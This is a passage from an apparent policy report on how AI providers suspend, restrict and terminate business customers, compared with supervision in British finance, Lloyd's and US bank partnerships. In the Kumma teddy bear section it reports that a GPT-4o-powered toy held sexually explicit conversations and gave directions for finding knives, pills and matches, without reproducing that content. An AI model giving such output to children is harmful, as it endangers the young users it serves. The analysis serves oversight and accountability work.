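A provider that controls the machines its model runs on can stop serving a customer within minutes. This can end a scam the same day, but it also stops the product for everyone using it honestly, and sometimes the provider will have suspected the wrong customer. A milder response is therefore better for most problems, and a provider that does suspend a customer needs a quick way to reverse the decision.

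### From a question to a permanent ban

Suppose the supermarket's assistant has started telling shoppers how many tablets to take. The provider could ask the chain what changed, or require it to correct the system prompt by Friday. If that didn't work, it could throttle the account, which means limiting how many requests it can send. It could also withdraw one feature, such as the one that lets shoppers upload photographs of their medicines. Suspension and termination would come last. A reasonable scale might look like this:

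| Response | Enough evidence | Notice | Chance to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | An odd pattern or a credible complaint | A few days to answer | The answer itself |
| Required fix | A specific fault that somebody has reproduced | A deadline | The customer can propose another fix |
| Throttling | Unusual volume, or signs of a stolen key | At the same time | Human review within a day |
| Loss of one feature or model | Repeated misuse of that feature or model | In advance, unless the harm is serious | Review by someone new |
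| Suspension | Strong signs of serious harm, or a refusal to fix a fault | In advance if waiting is safe | Urgent review by someone new |
| Termination | A serious or repeated breach, confirmed after review | About 30 days, unless the customer clearly meant harm | A full appeal before the ban becomes permanent |

A required fix should be specific enough to test. A toymaker can't prove that it has "improved safety", so the provider could instead require it to show that its toy still ends a conversation that turns sexual 40 minutes in.

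Throttling works well when the harm grows with volume, as with spam or distillation, but it does little about a dangerous toy, because one bad conversation may be enough to cause harm. Withdrawing the customer's access to a single model is often a better compromise, and OpenAI already does this as the last step of its automated warnings.

A provider should base its response on how likely the abuse is and how much harm each mistake would do, even if that means skipping steps on the scale. Suppose a provider suspects that a customer is running a scam that takes $20,000 a day from its victims. If the customer is honest, a suspension would cost the business and its users $3,000 a day. With a 30% chance of a scam, waiting a day costs $6,000 on average and suspending costs $2,100, so the provider should suspend the account while it investigates. With a 5% chance, waiting costs $1,000 and suspending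 costs $2,850, so it should ask the customer first. Suspending costs less than waiting when the chance of a scam is above about 13%.

These figures are invented, and a provider will rarely know the real ones. But they show that suspending a customer can be right even when the customer is probably innocent, which is a good reason to keep such suspensions short.

### What the contracts allow

Providers have given themselves more freedom than this scale would allow. Under clause I.3 of its commercial terms, Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its end users is breaking the law, the usage policy or the ban on competing products. It may also suspend a customer that has done nothing wrong, for example if serving it would become materially more expensive or one of Anthropic's suppliers has cut Anthropic off. Anthropic accepts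 no liability for the customer's losses from a suspension, including lost data and profits.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement is a little kinder to customers, though some details may have changed since.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to suspend for a breach | A reasonable belief | An actual breach |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts, at no set time | Reasonable efforts beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
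| Return of access | As soon as reasonably possible after the customer fixes the problem | Promptly, once OpenAI has verified the fix |
| Ending the contract for a serious breach | 30 days' notice, and the customer can save the contract by fixing the breach | The same |
| Ending the contract without a breach | 30 days' notice | Mostly at the end of the agreed term |
| Informal talks before arbitration | 45 days | 60 days |

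OpenAI's agreement also allows a milder step when a customer's end user misbehaves. OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and may suspend the account itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. In a security emergency, OpenAI must try to keep any suspension narrow. Anthropic's terms have no equivalent of either rule, though Anthropic could choose to act the same way.

The 30 days' notice protects customers less than it seems to, because Anthropic can suspend access on the first day if it believes a customer has broken the usage policy. The customer's product can then be down while the notice period runs. Clause I.3 sets no maximum length for a suspension. Many franchisees have some legal protection against sudden termination, but a business that depends on a model usually has only its contract.

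Arbitration is too slow to help a start-up whose only product has stopped working. Anthropic's terms allow either side to seek a court order, but a small company would need a lawyer within days and some evidence that Anthropic's belief was unreasonable.

Losing access can also be expensive. If OpenAI terminates a contract under the May 2025 agreement, any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due immediately. A start-up that had promised to spend $120,000 in a year and had paid $30,000 would owe the other $90,000 for a service it could no longer use. OpenAI can also suspend or terminate a customer's prepaid balance under its *Service credit terms*.

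Businesses that build inside ChatGPT have even less protection against being cut off. OpenAI's service terms of 13 November 2026 allow it to remove any GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT) for any reason and without notice.

### The Kumma bear

OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the company behind the Kumma teddy bear, after the consumer group PIRG tested the bear. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that PIRG bought four AI toys and fully tested three, because the fourth couldn't keep an internet connection. All three mostly avoided adult subjects in short conversations, but Kumma became sexually explicit in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. When a researcher raised a sexual topic, the bear added graphic detail and introduced new ideas, including role play between teachers and students. PIRG accepted that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions.

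Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose other models through a web portal. GPT-4o produced the sexual conversations and the directions for finding knives, pills and matches. The step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, which several news reports highlighted, came from a model made by the French company Mistral, so cutting off OpenAI's models would not have prevented them. Before a provider acts on a news story, it should check which answers came from its own model.

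PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day. According to Landymore (*OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*), FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit. An OpenAI spokesperson told Veltman (2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*) that the company prohibits any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. OpenAI acted on tests by adult researchers without waiting for a child to be hurt, which seems right for a children's toy.

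The spokesperson added that OpenAI monitors its services to enforce these rules. But OpenAI cut off its customer only after outsiders had published their evidence, as in Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military. The bear's conversations may not have stood out in OpenAI's traffic, but anyone could have found the problem by buying the bear for $99 and testing it for an hour. PIRG had also contacted OpenAI before publication to ask about companies that use its models in children's products, and OpenAI had referred PIRG to its usage policy. A provider that receives such a question should ask which products the researchers have in mind.

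FoloToy resumed sales later in November, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that Kumma's portal now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time. OpenAI had apparently restored FoloToy's access, but neither company confirmed it.

A week is very short for an audit of a whole product range, but the bear, Kumma, did improve. PIRG acknowledged that FoloToy had made changes after the audit, according to The National (2025). In December PIRG found that Kumma no longer explained kinks or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Kumma also did well in PIRG's tests a year later.

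OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension, so parents couldn't tell what FoloToy had to fix or whether anyone would check. OpenAI could have required someone not employed by FoloToy to hold hour-long test conversations with every model that owners could select. It could then have restored access for a trial period and watched the account more closely.

In March 2026 it became unclear whether FoloToy had ever regained access. The company was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore gives several possible explanations. FoloToy may have been making a false claim about its product, or running one of OpenAI's downloadable models instead. It may have opened a new account under another name, which PIRG's sign-up test suggests would have been easy, or been buying the model through Microsoft or an unauthorised reseller.

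OpenAI could have investigated this by buying one bear. An employee could have said something odd to it, such as "the purple walrus sells umbrellas on Tuesdays", while OpenAI's software searched incoming requests for those words. A match would identify the account behind the toy. If there was no match, OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to run the same search, and if that also found nothing, FoloToy's advertising was probably false. The search would work even for an account with zero data retention, and nobody would have to read a child's conversation. OpenAI may have done something like this privately, but it didn't explain how it knew that the ban was working.

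### OpenAI and Cursor

A provider can also cut off a customer without accusing it of anything. Cursor is an AI coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX announced in June 2026 a $60 billion deal to buy the company that makes Cursor, and completed the purchase in August.

On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because after Elon Musk bought Twitter, it broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX.

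Cursor's contract with OpenAI gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but refused to supply any future models, including its upcoming Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Cursor could choose an earlier end date.

OpenAI had a plausible safety reason. A popular coding tool sends a huge number of legitimate programming requests, which would make distillation hard to spot. OpenAI says it usually relies on custom contracts with large partners, but a new contract offers less protection if the other side has a record of breaking contracts.

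OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because it sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthens Codex and makes access to models a means of competing. SpaceX competes with OpenAI too, and in July it had released a model, Grok 4.5, together with Cursor. This case alone can't show whether competition mattered more than trust, but if OpenAI kept supplying a customer whose owner had a similar record and no competing products, that would suggest it did.

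Anthropic, by contrast, said within hours of the announcement that it would add computing capacity for its Claude models in Cursor, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). This is weak evidence that the risk was small, because Anthropic had a partnership with SpaceX and stood to gain Cursor's business.

The decision probably hurt Cursor less than it would have hurt a company with a single supplier. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for 5% of the tool's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*), though he had an obvious interest in playing down the loss. IDC notes that developers could also keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. OpenAI could then supervise and bill those developers directly, since they would have their own accounts.

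The law offers little help to customers whose provider cuts them off. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect only customers who choose to leave a provider.

A provider that cuts off a competitor should say whether it is punishing a breach, guarding against a future one or making a business decision. If it alleges a breach, the customer should get the evidence and a chance to answer. A business decision needs no evidence, but the provider should give enough notice for the customer's users to move elsewhere. If providers describe business decisions as safety measures, customers will have less reason to trust real safety measures later.

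### Mistakes and appeals

Some suspensions will be mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, or about 230 a day. That was 0.4% of all its bans, but only 3.5% of its bans led to an appeal.

For a business, a slow appeal can be almost as bad as a failed one. If a homework app loses access to its model in exam week and gets it back a month later, its users will have gone elsewhere. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in that period. If each took ten minutes, 46 people working eight hours a day could handle them, so a large provider can afford human review. It should review appeals from products with many end users first, because each day of delay affects more people.

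An honest customer also needs to know what to answer. Anthropic sent a user with a Russian passport a letter that mentioned only unspecified "signals", which gave the user nothing to correct or disprove. The usual objection to giving more detail is that abusers would learn to avoid detection. A provider can limit this risk by giving the rule and the times of a few offending requests without revealing how it found them. The customer can then look them up in its own logs. A security firm could show that the requests came from an authorised test, and the supermarket could find that a single shopper sent all of them.

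Someone who didn't make the original decision should decide the appeal, and should be able to restore part of the service before ruling. If the suspected harm is moderate, the provider could restore access with a low limit on requests while it investigates. It shouldn't do this for a suspected weapons project, where even a few answers could be dangerous.

### When a product stops working

When a provider cuts off a business, its users often get no warning. A shopper who loses a household-advice assistant can search the web instead. A clinic whose letters stop going out has a more serious problem, and a lonely person whose companion app stops working may be badly distressed.

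How quickly a provider should act depends on whether the end users rely on the product or are its victims. Cutting off a fake dating app at once protects its victims, but cutting off a clinic without giving it a few weeks to find another supplier could harm its patients. If a product is useful to most people and dangerous to some, the provider can look for a way to remove only the dangerous part.

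**Transition periods.** Anthropic's 30-day notice period may be enough to replace the model behind a simple writing tool, but it is probably too short for a hospital system that needs new tests and staff training. Cursor had 76 days, and its users could already choose other models. When a provider ends a contract for business reasons, it could give customers in medicine or education longer notice, since nothing dangerous happens during the notice period.

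**A provider could restrict a customer's access instead of ending it.** If it no longer trusts a homework app, for example, it could turn off open conversation but let pupils keep using the quizzes and marked exercises. It could also move the app to an older model, or require a system prompt that the provider has written. These restrictions take some engineering, so they make most sense for products with many users. The US export order of June 2026 covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a customer could keep its product running if it worked on an older Claude model.

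**Export of data.** Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer loses the right to use the service immediately on termination, and OpenAI deletes its content within 30 days. Anthropic's customers also lose access on termination. Neither termination clause promises time to download anything, so a business should keep its own copies of files, conversation histories and training examples. It can't take a fine-tuned model with it, but it could use the same examples to train another one. A provider could fairly offer a week of read-only access after termination, except to material that would be dangerous to return.

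A business can prepare for being cut off by arranging in advance to switch to another company's model, which also helps during ordinary outages. It has to test the second model as carefully as the first, because the same system prompt can produce different answers. Kumma's portal already let owners change models, so the bear could probably have kept talking after OpenAI suspended its maker, though one of the alternatives was the Mistral model that had explained how to light a match.

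Back-up suppliers protect the users of honest products but also make it easier for a dangerous product to survive a ban. The provider can't prevent this alone, but it can tell the customer exactly which fault led to the suspension. It can also share evidence of a serious danger with other providers, who should test the product themselves before they cut it off.

Whatever the provider decides, the business should tell its users what has happened, because the provider usually can't contact them. The contract could require a short message in the app when access ends, with a return date if the product is coming back and instructions for saving anything the user needs. For a companion app, the message should also say where to get help in a crisis.

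## How financial firms supervise those who act under their authority

For decades, financial firms have let other businesses act for them, and regulators have published a good deal about how supervision of those businesses goes wrong. A mortgage adviser may work under another firm's licence, a broker in Texas may issue policies for an insurer in London, and a phone app may offer accounts that a bank holds. Customers often know only the business they deal with.

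### Britain's appointed representatives

A British firm normally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to sell financial products or advise on them. An appointed representative can do this without authorisation because an authorised firm, called its principal, takes responsibility for that business. Professional Adviser's *AR numbers fall despite generating £13bn in regulated revenue* (2026) reports that 2,380 principals had 33,311 representatives at the end of September, an average of 14 each. More than a third were "introducers", which do little more than pass customers on to the principal.

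Suppose a mortgage adviser wants to work under a larger firm's licence. The firm must check that she is competent and financially sound, then tell the FCA about the appointment 30 days before it takes effect. It must also state what she will sell, whether she has worked under another principal and, if so, why that arrangement ended. These rules come from the FCA's *Improvements to the Appointed Representatives regime* (2022). The FCA originally proposed 60 days' notice but shortened the period after firms complained of disruption.

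Section 39 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires a contract between a principal and its appointed representative, and the principal must accept responsibility in writing for the representative's business. HM Treasury's *The Appointed Representatives Regime* (2026) explains that the principal is then responsible for what the representative does in that business "to the same extent as if he had expressly permitted it". The principal is responsible even for bad advice it knew nothing about.

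Every year the principal reports each representative's revenue and complaints to the FCA. The report also includes income from financial services that the FCA doesn't regulate, because customers may wrongly assume that the FCA's protection covers everything a representative sells, which the FCA calls the "halo effect". The FCA's *Appointed representatives data* shows that in 2025 representatives earned more from unregulated financial services (about £24.5 billion) than from regulated business (about £13.1 billion).

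The principal must review each representative, except introducers, at least once a year. It looks at the representative's managers and finances, and at whether the principal has enough staff to oversee the representative. The principal's board must also sign off an annual assessment of how well the firm supervises all its representatives.

If the principal can't fix a serious problem, it should end the arrangement and make sure somebody deals with any sales in progress. The FCA's *Principal firms embedding the new rules for effective appointed representative oversight* (2024) criticises firms that didn't check whether a former representative still claimed the connection on its website. OpenAI faced the same problem when FoloToy kept advertising GPT-5.1.

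A customer who loses money through bad advice complains first to the principal and can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the principal to pay. If the principal has gone out of business, an industry compensation scheme may pay up to a limit.

### How well principals supervise

The arrangement has a poor record. The FCA's *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime* (2021) found that principals generated 50% to 400% more complaints and supervisory cases than other authorised firms. Counting cases per firm exaggerates the difference, since a principal with 500 representatives does far more business than a single adviser. But principals also generated more complaints and cases per pound of revenue in every market the FCA examined.

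Principals and their representatives also accounted for 61% of the £1.1 billion in compensation claims between 2018 and mid-2019. These figures don't prove that delegation caused the harm, because some claims may have concerned the principals' own business, and firms that sell riskier products may be more likely to use representatives. The FCA nevertheless blamed much of the harm on principals that checked representatives poorly before appointing them or controlled them weakly afterwards, as its supervisors had seen in individual firms.

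The 2022 rules were meant to correct this. Two years later the FCA surveyed about 250 principals by telephone, and 96% said they were very confident they were applying the rules effectively. But one in five hadn't done the required checks, and fewer than a third said they looked at their representatives' websites, social media or leaflets, though this takes almost no effort.

The FCA also examined the paperwork of 23 firms. About 82% had completed their annual reviews, but only 43% of those reviews were good, so roughly eight of the 23 firms had a good review. The sample was small, though the firms were chosen at random. Some firms had based a review on an email exchange in which the representative vouched for itself. A model provider that relies on its customers' answers to a questionnaire would be doing much the same.

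Regular returns can be inaccurate. In April 2026 the FCA published a review of representatives that seemed to do no regulated business. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA sets out good and poor practice* (2026) explains that some were active, but their principals had put the business in the wrong category.

The number of principals has fallen by about a third since 2021, from around 3,600, while the number of representatives has fallen by about a sixth. The new rules and an annual levy of £250 per full representative, which the FCA introduced to pay for closer supervision, may have persuaded weaker principals to give up the role. Ordinary mergers could also explain some of the fall. Nobody seems to have published figures showing whether customers are now better off.

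### When the contract excludes the harm

A principal answers only for the business it has accepted, and the UK Supreme Court made this limit much clearer in April 2026. Kession Capital had appointed a representative, Jacob Hopkins McKenzie. Birketts' *Appointed representatives scope of principal firm liability* explains that Kession itself wasn't permitted to deal with retail clients (ordinary investors) and that its contract barred the representative from doing so. The representative dealt with them anyway.

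In 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled that a principal could be responsible even for activities it had expressly prohibited, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Supreme Court rules on the scope of liability of principals*. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It found that Kession, the principal, had no responsibility under the Act for anything its representative did with retail clients, according to *Supreme Court clarifies scope of liability under section 39(3) of FSMA* (Sims, Jagasia and Mallin-Martin, 2026).

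The ruling is fair to a principal that had no permission for the business and had forbidden it, but hard on the investors, who could not easily have known what a private contract said. It also means that a written ban can protect a principal from claims even if the principal does little to enforce it, although the FCA can still punish poor supervision. Model providers' usage policies carry the same risk. If a ban on children's products freed Google from liability for a toy, Google would have less reason to find out which of its customers make toys.

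The government wants to give customers in this position somewhere to complain. HM Treasury's *The Appointed Representatives Regime* (2025) announced reforms, which the 2026 consultation set out in detail, that would let the ombudsman order a representative to pay when its principal isn't responsible. Many representatives are small, so some may be unable to pay, and the compensation scheme might then have to pay instead.

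The government also wants firms to get the FCA's permission before acting as principals. At present any authorised firm can appoint representatives, even if it has never supervised anyone. The FCA could limit or withdraw this permission, which would stop a bad principal from appointing representatives without closing the rest of its business. Another proposal would let the FCA require a principal to make a senior manager personally accountable for overseeing its representatives.

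Existing principals would get the permission automatically. Which?, the consumer group, supports most of the package but objects to this part because of past misconduct in some networks. The objection seems right, since the FCA's evidence of weak supervision concerns these same firms. The government answers that making 2,400 firms apply would disrupt those that behave well, and that the FCA could still remove a permission later. The consultation closed in April. Buzzacott's *HM Treasury consultation launched as Appointed Representatives regime is under review* (2026) reported that month that the Treasury was still reviewing the responses.

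Most respondents to an earlier call for evidence defended the arrangement, though many were firms that use it. They argued that it lets small companies with new ideas enter the market cheaply and shops sell insurance alongside their goods. None of the 38 respondents wanted the FCA to have direct powers over representatives, because they thought this would blur the principal's responsibility. The same concern is an argument for regulating model providers rather than every business that builds on a model.

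### Coverholders at Lloyd's of London

Lloyd's is a market in which groups of investors, called syndicates, back insurance policies. A managing agent runs each syndicate and can authorise an outside company, called a coverholder, to issue policies on the syndicate's behalf. This lets a syndicate in London insure houses in Texas without opening an office there, through a local firm that probably knows more about those houses.

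Lloyd's has to approve the coverholder, and the managing agent must do its own checks on the coverholder's finances, staff and experience. The managing agent and the coverholder then sign a written contract, called a binding authority, that names the people who can issue policies and limits the kinds of risk, the places, the size of each policy and the total premium. A coverholder might be allowed to insure homes in Texas worth up to $1 million each and to collect $5 million in premiums a year. If somebody wants to insure a house worth $1.4 million, the coverholder has to ask the managing agent.

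The coverholder regularly sends the insurer a list, called a bordereau, of the policies it has issued, the premiums it has collected and the claims it has received. Many contracts require one every month. An underwriter can use it to see that 300 insured houses stand on the same stretch of coast, even though each policy was within the limits. A model provider can look for patterns across a customer's requests for a similar purpose.

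Managing agents also send auditors, who can visit the coverholder's office, pull a sample of files and compare them with the list. Syndicates that use the same coverholder can share one audit. If a managing agent ends the contract, the coverholder stops issuing policies, but the syndicate still has to honour those already sold. This protects policyholders from a sudden loss of cover and gives the managing agent a reason to act before the coverholder has sold too many bad policies.

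The syndicate pays valid claims. Customers usually can't see the contract that limits the coverholder's authority, so the syndicate may have to pay even if the coverholder exceeded those limits, provided the customer reasonably relied on its apparent authority. The syndicate can then try to recover the money from the coverholder.

Lloyd's tightened its rules after some expensive failures. In the 1970s, a syndicate run by Frederick Sasse gave underwriting authority to Den-Har Underwriters, an American firm that Lloyd's had never approved. Lloyd's already required approval, but nobody enforced the rule in time. Den-Har insured run-down buildings in New York, many of which burned, and the syndicate's members faced losses of around £20 million. Some refused to pay and sued.

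Regulators still have reservations about delegation in insurance. Hughes (2026), in *FCA outlines next steps with delegated authority deep dive*, reported in October that the FCA was preparing to send an information request about these arrangements.

### US banks and the collapse of Synapse

Many American finance apps are run by companies that are not banks. The company designs the product and finds the customers, while a partner bank holds the deposits. In June 2023 the three main federal banking regulators issued joint guidance on how banks should manage their relationships with outside companies like these. The guidance covers the relationship from start to finish, and a bank's obligations stay the same when another company does the work.

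Under the guidance, a bank should examine a company's finances, experience and legal compliance before signing a contract with it. The contract should give the bank access to the records it needs and the right to audit, and should cover subcontractors, complaints and what happens if the relationship ends. The bank should then keep monitoring the company, more closely where a failure would hurt customers badly. It should also plan how to move the service elsewhere or bring it in-house. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but examiners can act against a bank whose practices are unsafe.

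Synapse Financial Technologies connected apps to banks. It kept the records of how much each customer owned, while the banks held the money in large pooled accounts. A bank could therefore see from its own books that it held, say, $50 million for an app's customers, but not that $1,200 of it belonged to a particular teacher in Ohio.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May the main partner bank, Evolve Bank & Trust, lost access to Synapse's systems, and payments stopped. More than 100,000 people were locked out of accounts holding about $265 million. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the federal deposit insurer, found that the banks held about $180 million, $85 million short. She later estimated the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million, because the records were too inconsistent to produce a single figure.

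Some customers lost nearly everything they had saved. Yotta, a savings app, told CNBC that 13,725 of its customers had deposited $64.9 million and were offered $11.8 million. Federal deposit insurance didn't help them because it pays only when a bank fails, and none of the banks had failed.

A bank that compared its balance with its own customer records every day would have noticed a gap while it was small, and could have kept paying the customers whose balances nobody disputed. Better records would not necessarily have prevented the loss. If money had gone to the wrong place, a bank with a complete list would still have had to recover it.

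The Federal Reserve had found problems at Evolve in examinations in 2023. In June 2024 it ordered the bank to improve its risk management and its controls against money laundering, and to get approval before taking on new technology partners. It said the order was separate from the bankruptcy. In September the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed that banks keep direct access to records of who owns the money in such accounts and check the balances daily. It had not finalized the proposal by mid-2025.

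In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused Synapse of failing to keep adequate records. It sought a penalty of $1 because Synapse had little money left and a penalty of any size could make the victims eligible for money from the bureau's own fund. A principal's right to recover money from a business partner is worth very little once that partner is bankrupt.

Supporters point out that these partnerships bring cheap accounts to people whom large banks serve badly, and help small banks compete. They can fairly argue that Synapse's failure was a reason to fix the records rather than ban the partnerships. Most of the apps' customers at other banks never lost access to their money.

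A provider that sells through a reseller is in a similar position to Evolve. It may know the reseller and the total volume of requests, but not which businesses sent them. The new systems that leave conversations in a customer's own storage raise a milder version of the same problem. To avoid it, the provider needs its own record of who its customers are, how much each one uses and which serious alerts each has received, but not a copy of the text. It would then still have this information if a customer went bankrupt or lied.

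### What checks against money laundering achieve

Know-your-customer checks are part of a larger system in which banks also monitor payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities. After several decades, there is still little evidence that the system stops crime.

The costs are easier to see, though estimates vary. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and so has an interest in the subject, estimated that financial firms in the United States and Canada spend $61 billion a year on preventing financial crime. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a smaller burden at the 11 banks it examined. In 2018 the direct costs of the anti-money-laundering rules were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

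Most alerts lead nowhere. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million |
| Suspicious activity reports filed | More than 640,000, or 4% of alerts |
| Reports that led to a follow-up from law enforcement | 4% at the median bank |

If the 4% figure held for every bank, about one alert in 600 would have led to a call from an investigator. The survey probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can search them in a database without contacting the bank. The institute also wanted the rules relaxed.

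Authorities recover very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol found that EU authorities finally confiscated about 1.1% of estimated criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Ronald Pol, who researches the system's results, argued in 2020 that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered. All these figures rest on rough guesses about how much criminals earn.

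Defenders of the system reply that seizures are the wrong measure. A drug dealer who can't pay cash into a bank has to use slower and riskier methods, and some people may give up. The reports also help to solve crimes in which nobody seizes any money. In a GAO survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, an estimated 72% of staff who worked on investigations had used banks' reports between 2015 and 2018. That is good evidence that investigators find the reports useful, but it doesn't show how many cases would have failed without them, or whether a cheaper system could have produced the same reports.

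The checks also harm honest customers when banks decide that some kinds of business aren't worth the trouble. In 2024 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published figures from eight British banks, which had closed more than 140,000 small-business accounts in a year. Many closures had ordinary causes, such as missing information or a dormant account, and the banks attributed only about 4,200 to their "risk appetite". The total therefore doesn't show how many honest firms lost an account by mistake. Charities that work in war zones and firms that send migrants' money home have complained for years that banks turn them away as a class.

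A bank that suspects laundering often can't explain why it is closing an account, because tipping off the suspect is a crime. To protect other customers, Britain normally requires a bank to give 90 days' notice and a reason before it closes an account under a contract made since 28 April 2026, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. Model providers have no comparable law on tipping off, so they have less excuse for sending a letter that mentions only "signals".

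Judging by this evidence, identity checks by model providers will probably catch few offenders at sign-up. They may be more useful later, when an investigator wants to know who used an account to do serious harm. Under certain conditions, US law also protects banks that share information with one another about suspected money laundering. Similar protection might encourage model providers to share more information than they do now.

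### Finance and model providers compared

The differences are largest in reporting and in who pays.

| Step | In finance | At model providers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The principal checks competence and finances, and a regulator or Lloyd's is told or must approve | Often an email address and a card, with identity checks for some models |
| Contract | Limits written for each coverholder | Much the same usage policy for nearly everyone |
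| Reporting | Yearly complaints and revenue for representatives, often monthly lists for coverholders | The provider counts usage, but customers needn't report harm |
| Audit | Yearly reviews, file checks and visits | Questions at most, under the standard terms |
| Termination | An orderly end, with existing policies honoured | Suspension at once if the provider suspects a breach |
| Who pays | Usually the principal first, for business it accepted | The customer promises to cover many of the provider's losses |

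Liability, in the last row, changes the incentives for everything above it. A British principal supervises its representatives partly because their customers can claim against it. Model providers have used their contracts to shift that cost to the businesses that build on their models, and a provider may save money by supervising less until injured people can easily claim against it. The EU's new liability rules will put providers closer to a principal's position, at least for physical injuries.

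Financial principals and AI model providers both have a conflict of interest, because they often earn money from the businesses they supervise. Some British principals charge other businesses to use their licence, a service known as regulatory hosting, and the FCA now requires them to declare it. A model provider loses far more revenue by suspending its largest customer than by suspending a hobbyist.

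### What providers could adopt

**Limits for each customer.** A provider could approve the homework app for pupils aged 13 to 17, on one model, with up to 50,000 users, and require a new review before it grows further. The provider could enforce some of these limits more directly than an insurer at Lloyd's can. A coverholder can issue a policy above its limit, and the insurer may not learn of it until it receives the next list of policies. A provider can refuse requests for a model the customer hasn't been approved to use, or stop accepting new safety identifiers after the first 50,000. It can't enforce the age limit this way, because users' ages don't appear in the traffic unless somebody reports them.

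Customers with sensitive products could also send the provider a short report every three months. They might give the number of active users, complaints, closed accounts and injuries, and state whether children use the product. The FCA lets principals report some revenue in broad bands, such as £250,000 to £1 million, and a provider could also accept bands to save small firms time. The provider would have to define "complaint" carefully to avoid the kind of misclassified figures that the FCA found.

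The return is more useful if the provider compares it with data the customer doesn't control. The FCA praises principals that check a representative's monthly report against their own data. If a companion app reports 2,000 users but sends 90,000 safety identifiers, the provider should ask why. The provider should also call a customer that reports no complaints when its app's public reviews are full of them.

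Providers could also reserve the right to audit internal tools such as the insurer's claims system. For products sold to the public, they could copy the mystery shopping that the FCA recommends, in which someone poses as an ordinary customer. Principals don't have to warn a representative beforehand, and a provider shouldn't warn a toymaker either.

The provider and the customer should each name a person who is responsible. At the customer, this would be somebody who can change the product. At the provider, a senior manager should answer for how well the company supervises its customers, as the Treasury proposes for principals. The provider's board could also approve a yearly assessment of this supervision. Somebody outside the company should test that assessment, given how overconfident British principals were.

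### Where the comparison fails

An appointed representative needs a principal to trade legally. If its principal drops it, it must find a new one, and the new principal must tell the FCA why the last relationship ended. A business that loses access to one AI model can usually switch to another the same day, or download one, and nobody has to ask about its past. Providers could at least ask on their application forms why an applicant lost access to any earlier model. A dishonest applicant would lie, but the lie would give the provider a clear reason to end the contract later.

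A regulator can also fine any British principal or stop it from appointing anyone else. The regulator's supervision has been far from perfect, but it is the reason anyone outside these firms knows how many annual reviews were any good. Nobody publishes equivalent figures for model providers. The EU's AI Office mostly supervises the models, not how a provider chose or reviewed its customers.

The number of customers is a further obstacle for providers. A principal with the average 14 representatives could spend half a day a year reviewing each one, or seven working days in total. At that rate, a provider with 100,000 business customers would need 50,000 days, or the full-time work of about 230 people. It could still review the 500 riskiest in little more than one person's working year, but it would have to choose them well. Representatives are also more alike than a provider's customers, which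 might include both a toymaker and a biology start-up. Somebody who has reviewed ten mortgage advisers knows what to look for in the eleventh.

Financial transactions are easier to check than conversations because they come in standard forms. An insurance policy has an address, a sum insured and a premium, so a computer can check whether it breaks a limit. Money can also be counted, and it was eventually possible to estimate how much was missing even from Synapse's chaotic records. By contrast, two reviewers could read all of a companion app's conversation with a lonely teenager and disagree about whether the app had done anything wrong. A provider would learn very little from a monthly list of such conversations unless somebody read them.

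## How franchisors control franchisees

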